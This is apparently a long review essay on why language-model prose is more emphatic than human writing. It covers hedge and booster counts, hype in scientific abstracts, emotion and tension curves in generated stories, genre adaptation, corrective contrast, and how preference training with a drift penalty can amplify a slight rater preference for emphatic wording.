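The table gives mixed evidence that models are more emphatic than human writers. The models praised things as robust and, on average, used slightly fewer hedges than the human texts, but they never opened a sentence with "Absolutely". Models also differed from one another, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used about a third more hedges than the human texts.

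The zero count for "Absolutely" is weaker evidence than it seems. People often open a sentence with the word to agree with someone, and an essay question gives a model nothing to agree with. The human texts used it this way only about once per million tokens, and no model in the study wrote much more than a million, so at the human rate each model would have produced about one example. Finding none in a single model therefore means little. The absence of "it's worth noting" is even weaker evidence, because Mahapatra's main sample of human text did not contain the phrase either, which left no human rate to compare for most of the models.

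The instruction-tuned OLMo model's ratio for headings, about 2,097, is so high largely because of the human text used for comparison. Mahapatra compared most models with the Pile, a mixed collection that includes web pages, academic papers and computer code, but compared the OLMo models, made by the research institute Ai2, with another collection, Dolma. Headings were about 800 times as common in the Pile sample as in the Dolma sample. The instruction-tuned OLMo model wrote less than one heading per 1,000 tokens, and the same output would have had a ratio of about 2.6 against the Pile.

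Without the instruction-tuned OLMo model, the average ratio for headings falls from about 169 to about 8. The remaining models still used more headings than the human texts.

Mahapatra also did not match the topics. An essay on the ethics of genetic engineering is more likely to contain "fundamentally" than a random page from a training collection, whoever writes it. Mahapatra suggests that this mismatch, between the varied texts models learn from and the formal explanations people ask them for, causes much of the difference. A comparison with human essays on the same 15 questions would test that explanation. It would also be worth repeating the study with current models, since its commercial models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

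### Grandiose terms in scientific abstracts

Other researchers look for the influence of models in what people publish. In June 2025, Times Higher Education's *AI's hyperbole 'making journal abstracts harder to read'* reported that "grandiose terms" such as "unprecedented" and "exceptional" had become more common in scientific papers since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

*Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 823,798 abstracts in computer science, physics and mathematics, posted between 2014 and 2023 on arXiv, a website for papers that have not yet been through peer review. It tracked 100 adjectives and adverbs that, according to an earlier study, GPT-4 uses especially often. Some of these words, such as "innovative" and "valuable", praise the research, but others, such as "primarily" and "subsequently", are neutral.

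A closer analysis of computer science used 10,000 abstracts a year from authors in English-speaking countries and 10,000 from authors elsewhere. Between 2022 and 2023, the most common adjectives on the GPT-4 list became 12 to 14 per cent more frequent in both groups. In most earlier years, the frequency of a class of words had changed by no more than about 4 per cent. Times Higher Education reported a larger rise for computer science, of about 40 per cent within a few months, so the size of the change depends on the words and period chosen. In mathematics, the frequency of the favoured words barely increased.

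Over the same year, common superlatives such as "best", "most" and "highest" became about 6 per cent less frequent in both groups. Bao and colleagues interpret this as a move away from subjective emphasis. But "the highest accuracy" in a computer science abstract may be a measured result, so some of the missing superlatives may have been factual. Even so, words of praise increased while explicit rankings declined, and this mixed result is hard to reconcile with the headline about hyperbole.

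Bao and colleagues had only one year of abstracts from after ChatGPT's launch, and they could not tell which authors had used it. They acknowledge that their study does not establish that language models caused the changes. But the changes were largest among computer scientists and authors from countries where English is not the main language, the groups they would expect to use the models more.

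### Scientific hype before ChatGPT

Scientists were using more promotional language long before they had chatbots. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2023) examined nearly 2.4 million abstracts of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 1985 and 2020. It tracked 139 adjectives that, in grant applications, could often be removed or replaced with a more neutral word without changing the information. Of these, 133 became more common.

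"Novel" had the largest absolute increase, of 524 uses per million words. "Scalable" had the largest percentage increase, 19,964 per cent, but that was only 22 more uses per million. The trends closely resembled those in grant applications, so Millar and colleagues suspect that competition for funding encouraged some of the promotional language. Authors may also have an incentive to keep using it, if the finding in the title of *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* is a guide. That paper also describes earlier studies in which scientists used fewer hedges over time and biochemists used more boosters.

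Because the trend was already rising, comparing the years before and after ChatGPT's launch would show an increase even if ChatGPT had no effect. Researchers therefore need to check whether the increase sped up. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, counted Millar and colleagues' hype words in 17 million papers published between 2000 and 2024. The words became steadily more common in all 23 fields, and the growth accelerated from 2023.

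Cunningham and colleagues link this acceleration to AI because it coincided with a rise in words typical of AI-generated abstracts. However, the lists of hype words and AI words overlap, which produces some of the association. "Groundbreaking" is on both lists, for example, so a paper that used it would score higher for both hype and AI.

*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) found a similar pattern in abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where "sensational" language rose from 1.10 words per 100 in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. That is roughly one extra word in an abstract of about 155 words, the average length in computer science. The gap between machine learning and other fields widened faster after 2022, but the rise had begun years earlier.

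Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, made the earlier trend part of their calculation. They analysed 638,937 abstracts from artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine, and fitted this equation to the monthly rate of each feature:

rate = b0 + b1 × month + b2 × after + b3 × months since launch

Here b0 is the starting level and b1 is the monthly trend before ChatGPT. "After" is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, so b2 measures any jump at the launch. The most important term is b3, which measures how much the trend steepened or flattened afterwards. If a word had been gaining two uses per million words every month and kept gaining at that rate, b3 would be zero, however common the word became.

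Some emphatic features, such as "crucially" and lists of three items, began to increase faster in all four fields. Hedges declined in the artificial intelligence, statistics and biology abstracts but increased in the medical ones. Words of emphasis also accelerated most in the medical abstracts, so these were becoming both more emphatic and more cautious. Hubarava and Ineichen conclude that their results do not support a universal shift towards greater assertiveness.

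Of the dates tested as the turning point, November 2022 gave the largest change in trend for 19 of 20 comparisons. That makes a coincidence less likely, but machine translation, editorial fashions and changes in who publishes could also have contributed. Individual words are unreliable measures of models' influence. Use of "delve" rose sharply and then fell back, so anyone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the influence had faded.

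### When human writing contains model phrasing

All these comparisons need human texts, and recent ones are becoming hard to find. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, ran economics papers through the commercial AI detector Pangram. Pangram classified almost none of the papers from 2022 as AI-written. By 2026, it attributed at least one 300-word passage to AI in almost half of the papers on arXiv and roughly a quarter of the working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Detectors make mistakes, but the near absence of flagged papers in 2022 suggests that false alarms explain little of the increase.

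Even a little model text in a human sample can greatly reduce a ratio. Suppose a model uses a phrase r times as often as people do, and a share p of the supposedly human text actually comes from that model. The measured ratio is then:

r / (1 − p + p × r)

If some of the human sample was written by a model, the model can seem to have become much more like people when neither has changed. Graphite found that Gemini uses intensifiers, as a group, 13 times as often as people. For an intensifier with that true ratio, the measured ratio would be about 8 if the model had written 5 per cent of the human sample, and 3.25 if it had written a quarter.

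The measured ratio can also never exceed 1 divided by p. With 5 per cent contamination, no phrase could have a ratio above 20, however distinctive it was. Graphite avoided this problem by using human articles published before ChatGPT, so it could find ratios above 100. But its human articles are several years older than the models' articles, so some of the differences may reflect changes in how everyone writes on the web.

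People may also pick up phrases from models without using a model to write. Someone who reads "this matters" in ten AI-generated articles a day might begin to write it too. Hubarava and Ineichen suggest, but did not test, that a style spread by models can enter the scientific literature, where both authors and future models learn from it. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* notes that words ChatGPT favours, such as "intricate" and "commendable", are becoming more common in English, but the increase could come from imitation or from copying and pasting.

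It is also hard to tell where the phrasing in corporate documents comes from. *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026) reports that the financial magazine Barron's found the phrasing "it's not X, it's Y" in 208 documents in 2025. An executive who signed one of them may have asked a model to draft it, picked up the phrase from other people's letters or always written that way.

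Other writers are trying not to be mistaken for AI. Druck told Franzen about a colleague who joked about adding deliberate imperfections, and a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had put the em dash on a slide. These are anecdotes, and Graphite has not yet studied the behaviour. If enough people avoid a device because it sounds like AI, the ratio of model use to human use will rise even if the model has not changed.

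## How emphasis varies within a text and between genres

Counting intensifiers does not show where the emphasis falls. Two leaflets for guests in a rented cottage can have the same rate of intensifiers, even if one has them all in the section on the faulty gas boiler and the other has them spread across the sections on the garden, the towels and the bread bin.

No published study appears to have scored emphasis sentence by sentence in model and human writing. The closest studies measure other qualities that vary within a text, such as the emotion in each sentence or how uncertain a story's ending remains.

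### A worked measure of range

Suppose readers score each sentence of a six-sentence text from 0, for plain, to 3, for as emphatic as possible. These are invented scores for four texts:

| Text | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Strongest sentence above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: emphatic throughout | 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.83 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| B: one strong sentence | 0, 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 2.33 |
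| C: plain throughout | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| D: one plain sentence | 3, 3, 0, 3, 3, 3 | 2.50 | 1.12 | 0.50 |

The standard deviation measures how far the scores typically lie from their mean. It is the square root of the average squared difference between each score and the mean.

Text A has a high mean emphasis score, but five of its sentences tie for the top score, only 0.17 above the mean. Text B is mostly plain, so its one strong sentence scores 2.33 above its mean and a reader can find it at once.

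The standard deviation alone cannot identify the problem. It is the same for text C as for text A, though text C is very plain. It is also as high for text D as for text B, but in text D the variation comes from one plain sentence among five emphatic ones. The last column is a better measure of the reader's difficulty.

Trying this on real texts would require several readers to score each sentence, and a check that their scores agreed. Long texts are more likely to contain one extreme sentence by chance, so comparing the highest-scoring tenth of sentences with the rest might be fairer.

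### Tension and emotion in stories

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, came closest to drawing such a curve, though they measured tension rather than emphasis. They assumed that a story is tense when its ending is hard to guess. At each sentence, starting a tenth of the way through, they had one language model write 100 possible endings and another judge how many matched what happened. If 85 of the 100 were wrong, the story scored 0.85 at that point.

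They compared 261 stories from *The New Yorker* with 320 stories by ten models that led a creative-writing ranking:

| Measure | *New Yorker* stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Average tension | 0.765 | 0.630 |
| Average tension in the last fifth | 0.607 | 0.215 |
| Share of a peak left at the lowest of the next ten points | 52% | 23% |
| Share of points where the curve sharply reverses | 20.0% | 10.6% |

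The overall averages differ much less than the endings do. Near the end of a model's story, almost four in five guesses were right. In the last fifth, two collections of amateur stories also stayed less predictable than the models' stories, at 0.311 and 0.375, so the gap is not only between models and the most polished professionals.

A story's average tension does not show how much the tension varies, as two of the *New Yorker* stories illustrate. Ludmilla Petrushevskaya's "Poor Girl" has a very high average, 0.925, but its curve is nearly flat. Joy Williams's "The Fellow" averages only 0.403, but its curve reverses sharply at about a third of the points. Editors chose both stories, so a flat curve is not necessarily a fault.

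Five expert readers rated the tension of six generated stories, and their ranking roughly matched the measure's, with a correlation of 0.66, but six stories are too few to establish much. The judging model's results on individual endings are more reassuring. It agreed with the majority of readers on 68 per cent of them, close to the rate of about 70 per cent at which two readers agreed with each other.

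Tension and emphasis don't always occur together. A thriller writer can keep readers guessing in very plain sentences, while a breathless story can have an ending that everyone foresaw. Sui and colleagues argue that AI judges mistake emphasis for tension, rewarding urgent language and explicit emotional labels without checking whether the writer has held anything back. On the creative-writing ranking, an AI judge gave stories by GPT-5.2 an average of 83.8 out of 100 and the *New Yorker* stories 78.6. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because none of the judge's 22 criteria was tension.

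Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, found that 28 models' continuations of stories were less uncertain than the human originals, and that the gap was wider for fiction than for functional writing.

An older study, *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024), tracked emotional intensity through the plots of 819 film synopses from Wikipedia and matching synopses that GPT-4 wrote from the same titles, settings and genres. For each sentence, GPT-4 supplied three adjectives for the main character's feelings, and a dictionary of word ratings converted these into an intensity score. The human synopses scored higher throughout, and the gap widened after the midpoint. In the 440 synopses that trained annotators read, GPT-4 tended to place the major setback and the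 climax too early, which left less room to build up to them.

GPT-4 also wrote fewer unhappy endings. Stories of steady decline made up 1.3 per cent of its synopses, compared with 14.6 per cent of the human ones. However, the intensity curves are averages over many stories. Averaging flattens peaks that fall at different places in different stories, so a low average curve does not show that each story was flat.

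Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, looked at the emotion of individual sentences in more recent fiction. They cut off human stories at four points, between 40 and 90 per cent of the way through, and had versions of one open model, OLMo 32B, write the rest. A classifier then gave each sentence an emotion. For the *New Yorker* stories, the approximate shares were:

| Emotion of the sentence | Human ending | Base model | Fully trained model |
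|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model was more dramatic than the human writers, and the fully trained model was less dramatic than they were. In Li and colleagues' percentages, the trained model was closer than the base model to the human writers on conflict and surprise. On neutral sentences, the two models were about equally far from the human writers, in opposite directions. These figures do not support Li and colleagues' claim that further training moved the model further from the human mix.

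They also measured how far the subject jumps from one sentence to the next. The trained model's jumps were slightly larger on average than the human writers' (1.167 against 1.133) but varied less (standard deviation 0.095 against 0.117). Human writers more often stayed on one subject for a while and then changed it abruptly, a difference that the averages alone don't show.

The emotional change may be this large only in OLMo. Conflict and surprise together fell to about 20 per cent of its sentences, compared with 41 per cent in human writing. In the tuned versions of three other model families, the share was between 33 and 39 per cent. Li and colleagues did not test whether readers noticed any of these differences.

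A drift towards neutral emotion can be consistent with the complaint that models overdo everything, because the classifier labelled what a sentence was about, and a neutral event can be described in very elaborate wording. DeepSeek-R1's line about a laugh that pooled on the floorboards like amber might well count as neutral. Muted feelings described with relentless imagery would fit nostalgebraist's objection that the striking phrases never let up. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have scored both the feelings and the wording of the same sentences.

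### Narrators who state the theme

Writers can also emphasise a point by explaining it after the story has already shown it. For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had a model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, write stories from those prompts. Including the originals, there were 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words. Gemini 3 Flash answered 304 questions about each story, and it agreed closely with human readers on a sample of 240 answers.

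The narrator explained the theme in 77 per cent of the models' stories and 52 per cent of the human ones. A story about grief, for example, might end with the narrator stating what the mourner had learned. These figures come from a yes-or-no answer for each story, so they do not show how often or how forcefully the narrator explained the theme.

The models also conveyed emotion mainly through physical sensations and bodily metaphors in 81 per cent of their stories, compared with 38 per cent of the human ones. People named the emotion in 29 per cent of stories and models in 8 per cent. A short, plain sentence like "she was afraid" is an easy way to lower the intensity between stronger moments. Creative-writing teachers often recommend showing a feeling over naming it, but a writer who always describes a tightening chest and cold sweat instead loses that option.

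The events in Claude's stories escalated less than those of the other four models or the human writers, and its narrative voice was the most uniform. Yet Claude Opus 5, a later model, scored well above human writers for mannered prose in Graphite's comparison of web articles. The models and genres differ, but the two results suggest that restrained plots do not always come with restrained wording.

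The title of 404 Media's news report on the research, *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, is more forceful than the findings support. Russell and colleagues showed that the stories differ, but did not ask readers which they preferred.

### Sentence length and repeated phrases

Sentence length is much easier to measure than emphasis, and the results are mixed. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) reports that most model-written poems had more even line lengths than human poems and reused a smaller set of line endings. But *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction, found almost no change in the variation of sentence length after language models arrived. Many of the researchers who wrote those papers may have used a model lightly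 or not at all, and all of them could revise its output.

Varied sentence length is also a poor measure of how widely emphasis varies. A text that follows every long sentence with a three-word punchline will score highly for variation in length, although the punchlines are a large part of what makes it over-emphatic.

Repeated phrases may be more informative. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared about eight million tokens of model text with the same amount of human text. "One of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the model text and 870 times in the human text. The paper also examined a 2022 memoir that ChatGPT wrote about itself, with a human editor assembling the answers. In about 31,000 tokens, the memoir used "despite these challenges" 16 times and "spent countless hours" three times. After so many repetitions of "despite these challenges", a reader has little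 reason to think that the latest challenges were especially hard. The memoir is from ChatGPT's first weeks or months, though, and newer models may repeat themselves less within a book.

### Whether models adapt to the genre

A writer with good control of emphasis also uses more of it in some kinds of text than in others. The linguist Douglas Biber developed the standard way to measure such differences in 1988. He counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary, such as past-tense verbs and second-person pronouns, and grouped those that tend to occur together into six dimensions.

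One dimension runs from "involved" language, as in a chat between friends, to dense informational prose, and another from openly persuasive writing to neutral exposition. The remaining four separate narrative from non-narrative writing, references that depend on the situation from explicit ones, abstract from non-abstract information, and language composed on the spot from more carefully integrated prose.

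Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used these dimensions to test 16 models. They gave each model the first 500 words of a human text, had it continue in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author wrote next. Because human authors also change style within a text, the benchmark divides a model's average shift by a measure of the ordinary variation between the two halves of human texts.

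Most models moved towards informational prose and explicit references. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 had the most striking failure. Some of its continuations completely lost the style of their originals and clustered around −30 on the involved–informational dimension and 7.5 on the persuasive one, so they were heavily informational and persuasive regardless of the original text. Human texts shifted by an average of only 1.5 points on the involved–informational dimension between their halves.

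The base version of Llama 3.1 stayed closest to the human texts of all the models, so the neural network could follow a wide range of styles. In a comparison of two versions of GPT-3.5, tuning mainly changed fiction and left press and academic texts about the same.

Biber's dimensions are only indirectly related to emphasis. A doctor's leaflet can count as persuasive because it has many sentences with "should" and "if", even without a single superlative. Milička and colleagues give an example closer to what readers complain about. A memoirist explains, in fairly plain language, that she used to say "Hope so!" without really hoping. GPT-4.5's continuation exaggerated her personal, reflective style, calling hope "real, deep, soul-sustaining" and then "brave, grounding, life-giving".

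Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, described a situation to seven open models, such as contributing to an online story forum, and left them to infer the appropriate style. None of the models matched human writers in any of the five registers tested, and showing them up to three human examples usually helped only a little. The models' texts varied less than the human texts in four registers and more in the fifth, spoken conversation.

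However, human writers tended to score higher than the models on the persuasive dimension in both how-to articles and creative writing. This counts against the claim that models are more forceful than people in every genre.

Li and colleagues found strong signs of a single default level in fiction. The combined share of conflict and surprise in human endings varied by 17.8 percentage points across *The New Yorker*, stories from writing workshops and stories from a self-publishing website. In the trained model's endings, it varied by only 3.3 points. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) describes a similar loss of variation over time, in which human authors' writing changes more from year to year than models' versions of it do.

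### Corrective contrast by genre

Boggia measured one emphatic device, corrective contrast, in short texts that three sizes of Claude wrote from neutral prompts. A program searched windows of a few hundred words for patterns such as "not X, but Y" and "Not X. Y". The Epanorthosis Index is the models' rate of corrective contrast per 10,000 words divided by the human rate for the same genre. To test each difference, Boggia shuffled the labels "human" and "model" 5,000 times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that produced a gap as large as the observed one.

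| Genre | Human rate | Model rate | Index | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

In speeches, the models used corrective contrast about once every 300 words, compared with once every 670 for the human speakers. The two larger models accounted for the difference, using it about once every 270 and 220 words, while the smallest used it about as often as people did. In informal answers to questions, the models used it far less often than people did.

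The models varied their emphasis between genres more than the human writers did. Their rates ranged from 1.3 to 33.5, while the human rates ranged from 1.2 to 17.2. The models may have learned that speeches are grand and then overdone it, much as GPT-4.5 did with the memoir.

The evidence is limited, though, because Boggia had only 21 windows of informal model answers. If each window had about 300 words, a rate of 1.3 per 10,000 words means roughly one corrective contrast in the whole sample, and a second would have doubled the rate.

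Boggia also ran seven tests without correcting for their number. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30 per cent. The usual strict correction divides 0.05 by seven, which gives a threshold of about 0.007. The p-values for oratory and informal answers are both well above that. Boggia calls both results suggestive.

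The human speeches are also old and include addresses by Jefferson, Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt, so some of the gap in oratory could reflect a change in how people give speeches. All the model texts came from one company's models, so the results may not apply to other companies' models.

The program itself makes many mistakes. In a check on Italian texts, 82 per cent of the corrective contrasts it found in model writing were genuine, but only 17 per cent of those in human writing were. The rest were ordinary uses of "not" and "but". Boggia did not check the English version separately. If the same error rates applied, the corrected index would be about 11 for oratory and 0.8 for informal answers:

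(33.5 × 0.82) / (14.9 × 0.17) ≈ 11

(1.3 × 0.82) / (8.2 × 0.17) ≈ 0.8

Neither number is a reliable estimate, because the calculation uses error rates from another language and leaves out the contrasts that the program missed. But false alarms in the human texts would make the models' overuse in speeches look smaller than it is, and could explain most of their apparent underuse in informal answers.

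## How training makes emphatic wording more common

Boggia's prompts never mentioned corrective contrast, yet Claude used it heavily in speeches, so the habit must come from training. A base model learns emphatic phrases from its training text, and later stages of training change how often the model uses them. Outsiders can seldom inspect a company's training text or reward models, so most explanations rely on a few measurements and much inference. In the best-documented case of a habit from training, OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins for several months.

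### Promotional prose in the training text

Base models learn from many web pages written to sell something. Boggia lists advertising copy, motivational posts and landing pages, which open when someone clicks an advertisement. Corrective contrast suits these genres, as in the example "We do not sell products. We build experiences." Boggia thinks the device holds readers' attention there, so it appears often in the training text and models learn it. Boggia calls this influence plausible but has not counted how often the device occurs in that text.

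Claude associates corrective contrast with selling. When Boggia asked for promotional text, the models used it 26.4 times per 10,000 words, about 19 times as often as in their encyclopedia articles. Boggia had no human advertisements for comparison, so we can't tell from this figure whether the models overused it.

The same result shows a gap in the explanation. A base model continues a text in the register it finds, so learning from advertisements should make it good at writing advertisements without making its explanation of mortgage rates sound like one. Perhaps a friendly answer addressed to "you" resembles the many web pages that give advice in order to sell something, so the model writes it in their tone. Nobody seems to have tested this.

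Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, gives a similar explanation for the em dash. Many websites for programmers use Markdown, which formats text with ordinary characters, such as asterisks around a phrase for bold type and hyphens at the start of list items. Freeburg proposes that models learn from these pages to mark boundaries with dashes. When a user asks for plain prose, the headings and lists disappear, but the em dash can stay because it is also normal punctuation. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 28 Markdown features in ten samples, so some of the formatting habit exists before any later training. As with advertisements, nobody has published a precise estimate of how much of the training text is in Markdown.

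Writing one token at a time may also add a little emphasis. A model that has written "good" can strengthen it only by adding more words, as in "good, indeed excellent". Boggia considers this a minor influence because a well-trained model usually produces the right word the first time.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

In preference training, a reward model learns to predict which answers raters, the people who compare them, will choose. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two answers' scores into the predicted chance that a rater will choose one over the other. Suppose that an emphatic and a plain version of an answer contain the same facts and the emphatic one scores 0.2 higher. The predicted chance that a rater will choose the emphatic version is then 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or about 55%, though many raters would probably say that they had no preference.

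When developers then train the chat model with a penalty for drifting from its starting point, they try to maximise:

average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The Greek letter β (beta) sets the price of drift. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one lets it pursue slight differences in reward. In the best possible solution, each answer's probability follows a simple rule:

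new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1, and exp(x) means e^x.

If every answer is either emphatic or plain, the rule multiplies the odds of an emphatic answer by exp(reward gap / β). When a tiny share of answers moves from plain to emphatic, the gain per answer moved is the reward gap, and the penalty is β times the rise in the logarithm of the odds since training began. Moving more answers brings a net benefit until the gain and the penalty are equal, which happens when the logarithm of the odds has risen by the reward gap divided by β.

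Now suppose that the model starts with emphatic wording in 20 per cent of its answers, so the odds are 1 to 4, and that β is 0.1. The multiplier is exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4, which makes the new odds 7.4 to 4:

7.4 / (7.4 + 4) ≈ 0.65

Raters preferred the emphatic version only 55 per cent of the time, but the model now writes it 65 per cent of the time, up from 20. The result depends heavily on β. From the same starting point of 20 per cent, the share of emphatic answers becomes:

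| How often raters choose the emphatic version | Reward gap | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.2 | 14% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 23% | 40% | 65% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 27% | 65% | 93% |

When training penalizes drift only lightly, raters' preference for emphatic wording can be too weak for them to notice and still make the wording common enough for users to notice easily. In the top row, a slight dislike of the wording almost eliminates it.

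These rewards are invented. In real training, developers may stop well before the best solution, and differences in accuracy may affect the reward far more than wording does. The calculation also classifies each answer as a whole as emphatic or plain. If each emphatic sentence added 0.2 to the reward instead, the same arithmetic would apply to every sentence, and a ten-sentence answer would go from about two emphatic sentences to six or seven. An important sentence would then have few plain ones around it. Raters might mark an answer down for having too many emphatic sentences, in which case the rewards would not simply add up.

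The reward gap can also arise when no rater prefers emphatic wording. The better-informed answers in a set of comparisons may happen to be more emphatic, perhaps because a stronger model wrote them. Raters choose these answers for their content, but the comparison data records only which answer won, not the reason, so the reward model may learn to reward the wording as well.

### Repetition that raters do not see

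A rater comparing two answers can mark one down for using "crucially" five times, but cannot see that the model has given many other users the same opening line. The reward therefore seems never to account for repetition across answers. This is an inference from how the comparisons work, and no published experiment seems to have tested it.

With the figures above, a user who asks a chat model 20 questions a week would go from seeing a phrase like "here's the twist" in four answers a week to seeing it in thirteen. The first one might be mildly enjoyable, which is enough to produce a 55 per cent preference. Training then applies that preference to every answer, although raters were reacting to a single use of the phrase.

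Raters read many answers a day, so some may tire of a phrase and start to vote against it. But a vote can count against the phrase only when exactly one of the two answers contains it, and that becomes rarer as the habit spreads. If a share p of a model's answers contains the phrase, the chance that exactly one of two independent answers contains it is 2p(1 − p). That is about 46 per cent when p is 65 per cent, but under 10 per cent when p is 95 per cent, because both answers then nearly always contain the phrase.

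### Base models and tuned models

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models differed from human writers more than base models did, as would be expected if the later stages of training change a model's style. They compared Biber's grammatical features in parallel collections of human and model text, and the differences persisted in larger models. In the stylistic variation benchmark, the base version of Llama 3.1 also stayed closest to the human texts. However, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, describe the style that Reinhart and colleagues measured as dense and noun-heavy, which is not necessarily emphatic.

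In *Why does ChatGPT "delve" so much?* (2025), Juzek and Ward identified 21 words whose rise in scientific abstracts probably came from language models. They found no evidence that the network's design, the method of picking tokens or the raw training text was responsible. Comparisons between models were consistent with a role for preference training, but an exploratory online study was inconclusive because participants seemed to react to "delve" differently from the other words. In their follow-up, *Word overuse and alignment in large language models* (2026), they imitated the rating process and found that participants systematically preferred versions of a text that included certain words.

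"Delve" and "intricate" are not especially forceful words, so this research applies to emphasis only by analogy. Boggia argues that if preference training can spread a word, it can also spread a construction such as corrective contrast, but acknowledges that this is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is reasonable because raters judge whole answers, so training can reward any feature that winning answers share. But Boggia tested only tuned models, so we can't tell from the speeches which stage of training was responsible.

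Some comparisons don't fit this account well. In the story endings that Li and colleagues studied, the base model wrote far more conflict and surprise than the fully trained model. Comparing a base model with a tuned one also captures the effects of everything the developer did in between, including instruction tuning. If the example answers used in that step, written by people or models, often had grand phrasing, a chat model could learn it from them before raters judged any of its answers.

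### Do raters favour emphasis?

The calculation produces more emphasis only if the reward model scores emphatic wording slightly higher. Boggia says that raters tend to prefer answers that sound confident, incisive and committed. The research on this looks at hedges and assertiveness. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined ratings that developers use in preference training and found that people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) varied how assertive answers sounded and found that this skewed raters' judgments of how many factual errors the answers contained. Their preliminary results also suggested that training on human feedback made models more assertive.

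An assertive sentence can still be plain, as in "The lift is broken", which has no hedge or superlative. These studies make it likely that preference training removes hedges and adds boosters, but extending them to dramatic contrasts and striking images requires a further inference. There is also a little evidence against the effect. *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model* (micjm, 2026) found that models with more confident wording did no better on one leaderboard, though the test covered only 12 models.

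cmart raises a broader objection. Perhaps millions of small choices by raters have led Claude to the style that people prefer overall. But authors have been competing for readers for centuries, and if readers had wanted this style, much more of the written record would sound like Claude. cmart adds that Anthropic's own essays and research reports are in an easy, almost conversational style that sounds nothing like Claude. The company may have other reasons for that, such as wanting the public to see that people are in charge.

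The objection is a good argument against the idea that readers want over-intense prose, but the calculation requires only that raters slightly prefer an emphatic answer when they see it once. People who recommend a novel have usually finished it, so their recommendation takes account of the fiftieth striking sentence as well as the first. A rater comparing two short answers hasn't read enough to judge the effect of that repetition. Training can also amplify a small preference more than publishers do. If one style won 55 per cent of sales, publishers would still print plenty of the other, but a model trained with a β of 0.05 would almost abandon it.

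Audiences have also sometimes rewarded a similarly emphatic style. Quintilian complained about speakers who turned every sentence into an epigram because epigrams were in fashion. Advertising may reward it too, since an advertiser has only a few seconds to win over a reader who may never return.

cmart also considers a less accidental explanation. Because GPT-5 and Gemma 4 write more normally, cmart concludes that Claude's voice is at least partly Anthropic's choice. In the most speculative version, some of the staff want people to be able to recognise Claude's prose, so they give it verbal markers on purpose. cmart offers no evidence for this, and the other explanations do not need it.

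### When tuning removes a device

Freeburg's measurements show that tuning can also remove a stylistic device, in this case the em dash. Twelve tuned models from five companies wrote essays on ten everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09 and DeepSeek V3 used 6.95, while Meta's two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 was within the human range.

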